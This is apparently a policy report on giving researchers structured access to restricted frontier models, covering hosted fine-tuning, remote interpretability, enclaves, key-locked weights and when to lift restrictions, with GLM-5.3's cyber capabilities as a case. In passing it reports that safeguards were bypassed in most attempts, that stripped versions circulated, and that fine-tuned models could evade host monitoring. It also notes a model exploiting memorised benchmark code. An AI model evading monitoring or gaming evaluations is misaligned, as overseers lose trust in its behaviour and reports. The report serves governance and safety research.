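For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access different fields use. Almost every project involved sending prompts to a model and reading the answers. Nearly three-quarters of the papers on alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, also involved fine-tuning a model. Interpretability research needed the most access. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied solely on an ordinary API, compared with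 five of the 15 evaluation papers.

Seven interviewees, all at universities, said their access to models limited which projects they could pursue. Researchers also need information about the model, such as how it was trained. One researcher published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed a particular training method, then learned that the company had not used that method.

### Hosted fine-tuning

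Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service's documentation, users write a short program on their own computer and leave the heavy computing to the company:

1. The researcher chooses a model and supplies training data and a loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's output is from what the researcher wants.
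2. Tinker runs the data through the model and calculates which changes would improve the score.
3. The researcher tells Tinker to apply the changes, then repeats the process with more data.
4. The researcher asks the trained model questions to see what it has learned.

Tinker leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Many projects can then share one copy of the original model, which reduces the cost (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Users can download the extra weights they have trained. With a restricted model, these would be of little use to anyone without the original.

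Tinker's LoRA fine-tuning is enough for many fine-tuning attacks, but a model that resists LoRA might still be vulnerable to an attacker who retrains all its weights. Tinker's loss functions also use only the model's output, which rules out training methods that act directly on its internal activity.

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggests that most machine-learning research inside AI companies could use an interface like Tinker's or much weaker models, with interpretability the main exception. Redwood, an AI safety organisation that had early access to Tinker, also warns that users might train a model to misbehave in ways the host's monitoring misses. Nobody yet knows whether hosts can reliably prevent this.

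Tinker hosts open-weight models, so it shows that hosted fine-tuning is practical, not that a host can keep restricted weights from leaking.

### Remote access to a model's internal activity

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US government-funded project led by Northeastern University, lets researchers look inside large models without downloading them. An experiment works as follows:

1. The researcher uses a free program called NNsight to specify which internal values to read or change.
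2. NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF carries out those operations while the model processes the researcher's prompt.
4. NDIF returns the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and increases the activity of three units inside the model. The change reverses the meaning of the model's answer, which might become "lie".

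NDIF makes it easier to study large models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on a widely used knowledge test, although much better open-weight models existed. They suspect this was partly because large models are hard to run. In their speed tests, NDIF was faster than a researcher's own computing cluster for models with 3 billion weights or more, because NDIF keeps its models loaded. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models.

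NDIF also hosts only open-weight models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could use the same design for closed ones. NDIF has users work with a copy of the weights so that they can't alter the shared model. A company with a closed model would also have to stop users from saving that copy. It could reject any operation that returned weights, which is easier when researchers submit a list of operations than when they can run any code.

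### Secure enclaves and protected hardware

A secure enclave for weights would work much like the ones statistical offices use for data. Approved researchers could run almost any code on the model, but someone would check the results before releasing them from the enclave.

Researchers can do nearly every kind of study in an enclave, including retraining all the weights, but they cannot take a modified model out, and checks on their results slow them down. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) recommend safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and records of which files each person opened.

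Protected hardware replaces some of this supervision with encryption. Engineers often call the protected part of a chip a secure enclave too, but it works differently:

1. The developer and the researcher agree on a program, and each encrypts what they want to keep secret.
2. The chip produces a signed report identifying the program it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the report and, if it is correct, sends the chip a decryption key.
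4. The chip runs the program and releases only the results that both sides agreed to.

The developer can test a model this way without learning the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator never sees the weights. But interpretability researchers often use one result to decide what to examine next, so getting both sides to approve each new program would be slow. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools still need all the parties to be online at once and are not yet efficient enough to rely on for large computations. The machine should stay in a guarded data centre, because someone who can open it has more ways to attack the chip.

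### Which studies each form allows

The table gives rough judgements. "Unlearning" means trying to make a trained model forget something, such as how to make a weapon, and then testing whether the knowledge comes back.

| Type of study | Hosted fine-tuning | Remote access to internal activity | Secure enclave | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Very little | Most experiments | Nearly everything | Analyses planned in advance |
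| Fine-tuning attacks | Common attacks, but not retraining all the weights | Small trials | Nearly everything | Attacks planned in advance |
| Unlearning | Attempts to restore the knowledge, and some ways of removing it | Small trials | Nearly everything | Tests of a finished method |
| Evaluation | Yes, including after fine-tuning | Yes, with a view of the model's internal activity | Yes, unless the test needs the internet | Yes, with secret questions |
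| New architectures | No | Very little | Rebuilding a large trained model in a new form | No |

Access without a copy of the weights seems to suit research on new architectures (network designs) poorly. But this research rarely needs a restricted model, because researchers can usually try a new design by training small models from scratch.

### Hubs that run models without sharing them

Some hubs already offer a simpler version of hosted access. In October 2026, WriftAI, a site that runs models in its cloud, began letting developers mark a model as "restricted", which means anyone can run it but only its owner can download it (WriftAI, *Models can now be restricted*, 2026). Before that, developers who wanted others to run a model had to let them download it too.

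This setting protects the owner's files but doesn't keep dangerous people from using the model. A hub would have to combine it with checks on users before hosting something like Terrier. Users also get only the output, which is enough for basic evaluation but not for the other studies in the table.

Research institutions, as well as companies, can host models. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States runs language models and scientific models on its supercomputers for researchers, according to Lab Manager's *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*.

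### Public weights with locked abilities

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, a June 2026 paper by researchers in Canada, proposes Tiered Language Models, which restrict access to a secret key instead of the weights. The key is a list of swaps that moves about 5% of the weights to different positions. The developer first trains the model to work with and without the swaps, then teaches it the restricted material only with the swaps applied, while penalising changes to the public version's behaviour.

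Developers have to plan for the key from the start, because swapping weights in a model trained without one can damage it. In Qwen3-8B, swapping 5% of the weights lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 74.7% to 50.8%. Training with a key can add as little as 5% to the computation required.

The researchers tested the method on harmless material, because their models were too small to learn anything dangerous:

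- **Spanish:** the 650-million-weight model improved at Spanish with the key but not without it.
- **Following instructions:** with the key, the same model's win rate on a standard test rose from about 50% to over 85%. Without it, the rate fell to about 15%.
- **Facts:** the 180-million-weight model memorised the details of 400 invented people. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

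The researchers then tried to extract the facts without the full key. Fine-tuning the public version on half of the invented people revealed nothing about the other half. They also tried using part of the key, but the model recalled almost nothing until they had more than 90% of the swaps.

The fine-tuning result is less reassuring for dangerous skills, because learning to exploit a few software flaws makes someone better at exploiting others, while learning one invented person's salary doesn't help with guessing another's. The public version also memorised the half of the facts it was shown as quickly as a model that had never seen any of them. The lock may hide what a model knows, but it does not stop an attacker with suitable training data from teaching the public version the same thing.

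If the whole key leaks, the developer cannot change the lock on copies already downloaded. The key would be only about 270 kilobytes, even for a model with 100 billion weights. Everyone in a tier would have the same key, so a leaked key would not reveal who leaked it. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a few attacks and have no mathematical proof of security. For now, a developer should not rely on this lock to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

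### Dependence on the host

Researchers who use a host's computers need its continued permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access to the internals of leading models is very limited and still up to the developer. Even invited testers may get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

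Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an access programme mediated by an independent body. The developer could promise each approved project a fixed period of access, which only that body could end early. A university or national laboratory could also host the model, but its copy of the weights could then leak too. Solaiman and colleagues warn that selecting researchers by priority field could exclude useful contributions from people outside those fields, so whoever chooses the projects should leave room for unexpected ones.

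The host can also see what researchers are working on. A developer might learn about a paper criticizing it months before publication, or copy a competitor's idea. The independent body could keep the logs and show the developer only signs of misuse. Protected hardware would hide more of the research, but complete privacy would remove the monitoring that makes hosted access safer than a download, so researchers who study dangerous models will have to accept some surveillance.

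Cost mostly favors hosted access over giving researchers a copy. A laboratory could spend about $1.1 million over three years to hold one large model securely, whereas NDIF is free for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for a safety project. However, large experiments can be expensive on commercial services, and a host that relies on grants may run out of money.

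Repeating a study is harder if the host retires the model. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that companies often make older models unavailable. A host that promised to keep old versions could publish a hash of each, so that an auditor could confirm that none had changed. Hosting can also make studies easier to repeat, because an NNsight experiment is a file that another approved researcher can run on the same model without rebuilding the original laboratory's set-up.

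### Extracting a model through its outputs

A user might copy a hosted model a little at a time. The crudest way is to collect many of its answers and train another model to imitate them, which copies some of the hosted model's skills but not its weights. More detailed access reveals more about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out a model's size and design from the probabilities it gave to possible next words, and they warn that access to internal activity could help someone recover some of the weights.

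The host can limit how much data each person takes out, but a tight limit would also hinder honest research. Suppose Terrier has 80 layers, each producing 8,000 numbers for every word it reads. At two bytes per number, saving them all takes about 1.3 megabytes per word, so a limit of one gigabyte a month would allow fewer than 800 words. Researchers would have to do most of their calculations on the host's machines and take out only the results, as NDIF already allows.

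Nobody has good figures for this risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of different kinds of access on model theft as an open question. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) found little evidence about the risks and benefits of access in general, and suggested that developers consider interfaces they can withdraw, such as hosted fine-tuning. A host should therefore start with small allowances and raise them for projects that need more.

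### When a copy is still necessary

Some work cannot happen on the host's machines. A national laboratory might want to use Terrier to look for flaws in a power grid's control software but be forbidden to share that software. Researchers who study how a model runs on unusual chips need it on those chips. A copy may also be the only option when no host offers an enclave and the study requires changing all the weights.

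The hub should ask applicants for Terrier's weights which step in their project they couldn't do through hosted access. It could then reserve the eight copies for projects that need them and offer the other approved researchers the most limited form of hosted access that suits their work.

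## Delaying release and moving models between tiers

The hub in the earlier example gives copies of Terrier, the invented code model, to only eight holders, because a leak would give attackers a skill they can't get elsewhere. Once people can download an equally good model, leaking Terrier would do little extra harm, but researchers would still have to apply, pay for secure enclaves and account for every copy. A restricted tier therefore needs an end date, or at least a date by which someone has to justify keeping it.

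### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The right date depends on how soon a public model of equal ability is likely to appear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that recent open-weight models did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

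AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. About a quarter require only a general technical background, while eight would normally require more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and compared the release dates.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

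The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs similar comparisons. It has assessed GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026) and DeepSeek V4 (summarised in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The newest figure covers GLM-5.3 and comes from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

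| Open-weight model | Skill tested | Similar closed model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacking a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking in general | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
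| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall ability | Leading US models | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking in general | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months | Barry |

Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the last row does not show that the gap has widened again. The hacking figures also cannot be applied to biology.

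A lead can also shrink quickly. In July 2026, the two institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall. Five weeks later, people could download GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% in its developer's own tests.

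### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. The company had made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says these skills developed faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not meant it to become so good at exploiting them.

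Selected security partners got access to GLM-5.3 first. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names two universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, and several Chinese security firms. Tests had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects by the time of the announcement. Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that the model was available to paying subscribers from the first day.

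Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the licence lets people modify, share and sell the model, with one unusual condition. A company that sells hosted access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This condition might make the largest cloud providers more careful, but it doesn't affect an attacker with their own servers. Z.ai had released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, a day earlier under the MIT licence, without the condition.

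On 29 September, Anthropic published its assessment of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. It also cites CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

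Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if people consider open weights dangerous, but testers with less at stake got similar results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

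### What the two weeks achieved

Outsiders can see some of the results of Z.ai's delay, but they cannot judge the work done inside the company. Cornelißen goes further and thinks they cannot judge what Z.ai achieved with the delay.

Z.ai said it would use the time to strengthen the model's safeguards. Irregular tested the version that Z.ai officially released and encountered no refusals, so any improvement was too small to matter for hacking. By the end of September, people were also sharing versions with the safeguards removed, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026).

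The delay also gave software makers a little time. If they had learned of all 2,436 flaws on 14 August, they would have had to fix 174 a day to finish before the weights came out, and their customers would still have had to install the updates. Z.ai could make the delay easier to judge by publishing how many of the flaws had a fix by 28 August.

Defenders had already had a much longer head start from Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Selected organisations got access to it in April and found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. So between four and five months after Anthropic's partners got access, attackers could download a model that performed nearly as well in those tests. Z.ai's delay accounted for only two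 weeks of that gap.

The delay may not have needed to achieve much. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves Z.ai no logs to examine. Cornelißen argues more convincingly that anyone with the hardware to run even the most compressed version, which takes up 217 gigabytes, could have afforded a hosted account. With the weights, they no longer have to worry about a provider blocking them. Defenders also benefit from avoiding such blocks. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in after the safeguards on leading US models hindered the work.

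OpenAI released GPT-2 much more slowly in 2019. It published a small version, with 124 million weights, in February, and larger ones in May and August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders therefore had nine months to study weaker versions before they could download the strongest, whereas Z.ai published its smaller model only one day before the larger one.

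### Rules for ending a restriction

A hub could end a restriction under any of these rules, or combine several.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | A date announced at release | The hub, in advance | The developer asks for a long period so that it can go on selling hosted access |
| Comparable public model | A downloadable model does about as well | The hub's evaluators | The developer picks the test that gives the answer it wants |
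| Defences ready | Software makers have fixed most of the serious flaws the model can find | Security agencies and software makers | A software maker delays its fixes to keep the model restricted |
| Renewal with fresh evidence | The restriction lapses unless new tests show that it still helps | An outside panel | The developer submits tests that make public models look weak |
| Thinking Machines' stages | Evidence that the next, wider stage is safe | The developer | The developer stays at the stage that earns it the most |

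Researchers can plan around a fixed end date, but choosing one is hard. In the Terrier example, public models gained 26 points in two years. At that pace, a public rival would need about 20 months to close Terrier's 22-point lead. But progress can be much more sudden. GLM-5.3 came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.2 and scored 30 percentage points higher on ExploitBench. A hub should therefore set a short period, perhaps four months, and reassess when it ends.

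Whether a public model is comparable to a restricted one can depend on the test. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). It also completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. A developer could cite the first result to justify publishing a model like Mythos 5, or the other two to justify keeping it restricted.

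Commentators can make the same mistake. SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that GLM-5.2 had already undermined the case for restricting Mythos, but AISI and CAISI found GLM-5.2 equal only to Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. The hub should choose its tests before it knows which models it will compare, and the tests should include the steps that stop most attackers.

Memorised answers can also make a public model look more capable than it is. Irregular examined successful runs from tests where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code, and found that the model's memory of the code contributed to about 80% of them. A hub that relied on such a test might lift a restriction too early.

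A rule that lifts the restriction once defences are ready comes closest to the purpose of most delays. An article in Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on better security. A temporary restriction could give them time to do that. The hub could set a deadline so that slow software makers can't prolong the restriction. Google's Project Zero sets a similar deadline, giving companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

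**Renewal with fresh evidence.** Under this rule, a restriction lapses unless whoever wants to keep it makes the case with new evidence. The panel should therefore commission its own tests, fine-tuning the public models as thoroughly as the restricted one. But a dangerous model could become public just because the panel missed its deadline. Moving the model to the identity-verified tier would be little safer, since one of thousands of new holders would probably leak it. A safer default would be to open hosted access to everyone and keep the weights in their current tier until the panel decides.

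Thinking Machines proposes a longer staged path. Vetted defenders and safety researchers would first work with the model on the company's servers. The public would then get monitored hosted access, so the company could see how people try to misuse the model while it can still intervene. At each point, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, so it might never publish the weights. It also wants the stages to move fast enough for defenders' lessons to stay useful.

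Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish more detail, but until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a pause is due to caution or commercial interests.

The hub could review Terrier's restriction every four months and lift it early if a comparable model appears. Suppose the best downloadable model at the first review scores 48 after the evaluators train it for attacks. Terrier scored 52, and chance could account for a difference of four points, so the hub would publish Terrier. If the best downloadable model scored only 35, the panel could renew the restriction for another four months.

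### A timetable for one researcher

Suppose the hub lists Terrier on 1 February 2027 and an equal model becomes public four months later, at the short end of AISI's range. A university researcher applies on the first day, and everything goes smoothly:

1. **1 March:** the hub approves the project after four weeks.
2. **29 March:** the university and the developer sign the agreement after another four weeks.
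3. **12 April:** the university finishes installing and testing the model in an enclave it already has.
4. **1 June:** anyone can download an equal model.

The researcher has Terrier for 50 days before the restriction loses most of its purpose. Someone who applied on 1 March would have it for only 22 days.

The next table shows how long researchers would have under other assumptions. The last column assumes that setting up an enclave takes eight months, the shorter end of the range Tapert gave NIH, and that the other steps happen during that time.

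| Time until an equal model is public | One week to get access | Ten weeks to get access | Eight months to get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 weeks | 7 weeks | None |
| 7 months | 29 weeks | 20 weeks | None |
| 10 months | 42 weeks | 33 weeks | 9 weeks |

Even these figures may be optimistic. AISI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so Terrier would have the full four months only if it were as good as the best closed models when the hub listed it. If it were already two months behind them, a public model as good as Terrier might appear before the university had finished installing it.

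Researchers planning a year-long study therefore have little reason to seek restricted weights unless they need that particular model. The tier is most useful for quick work, such as testing safeguards or looking for flaws that software makers should fix before the model becomes public. Because the window is so short, it is even more important to approve enclaves in advance.

A short restriction also lets a developer approve more people. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year and nothing else can cause a leak, a developer that accepts a 5% total risk can approve 51 people for one year or 153 for four months. The gain would be smaller if leaks are most likely in the first few weeks, as the cases of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA suggest.

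### Developers who cite each other

Suppose two developers have equally capable models in restricted tiers, and each says that the other is about to publish. If their hubs accept this as a reason for release, both models become public even though neither had a public rival. A hub should therefore count a rival model only if its own evaluators have downloaded and tested the weights.

An announcement that weights will be published is not enough. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. During those 11 days, a competitor could have cited Kimi K3 although nobody could download it yet and Moonshot AI could still have changed its plans. The two hubs could also have one panel review both models on the same date, so that neither developer gains by publishing first.

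If a hub treats leaked weights as public, an impatient employee could end a restriction by leaking the model. If it doesn't, honest researchers keep waiting while others have the files, as happened with LLaMA. Once a leaked copy is circulating widely, the hub should probably give researchers access to the model and bar whoever leaked it from future models.

### When an equal public model does not make release safe

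Once an equally capable model is public, restricting a dangerous biological model no longer keeps its capabilities out of reach. The danger remains, though, because defences against biological threats take a long time to build. Under the usual test of marginal risk, which counts only the risk a release would add, the hub would release its model as well.

That would add some risk even if both models had the same score, because the second might be easier to use, run on cheaper hardware or be better at a different part of the work. If any of these differences matters, the hub should keep the second model restricted and ask other hubs to gate the first. Determined people would still find copies of the first, but fewer casual users would. If the models are interchangeable and the first remains easy to get, restricting the second mostly slows researchers down.

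The rule on defences could replace the rule on comparable models here. For example, the hub might wait until companies that make DNA to order reliably screen their customers' requests. This could take many years, so the panel should still check regularly whether the restriction is doing any good.

### Models that prove more dangerous after publication

GLM-5.3 shows how a published model can become more dangerous than its first tests suggested. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and all the improvement came from further training. Another developer with enough skill, data and computing power could have made something similar from GLM-5.2's public weights, even if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private.

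Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, the response to a published model that turns out to belong in the red zone has to come from the wider ecosystem. A hub could take several steps at once:

- stop serving the files and gate any new versions
- hold uploads that resemble the model until someone has reviewed them
- warn security agencies and the makers of affected software, and give them the test results
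- ask large cloud companies to watch for customers using the model in attacks

None of this would recover existing copies, and torrent archives might go on sharing them. Removing the model from the hub would also take it away from the researchers and defenders best placed to study the problem, so the hub should move it to the vetted-researcher tier instead.

The framework also recommends retesting a model whenever its developer significantly changes the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A hub could go further and retest its most capable public models every few months, using the best training methods then available. If a model scored much higher than before, defenders would at least know which attacks to prepare for.
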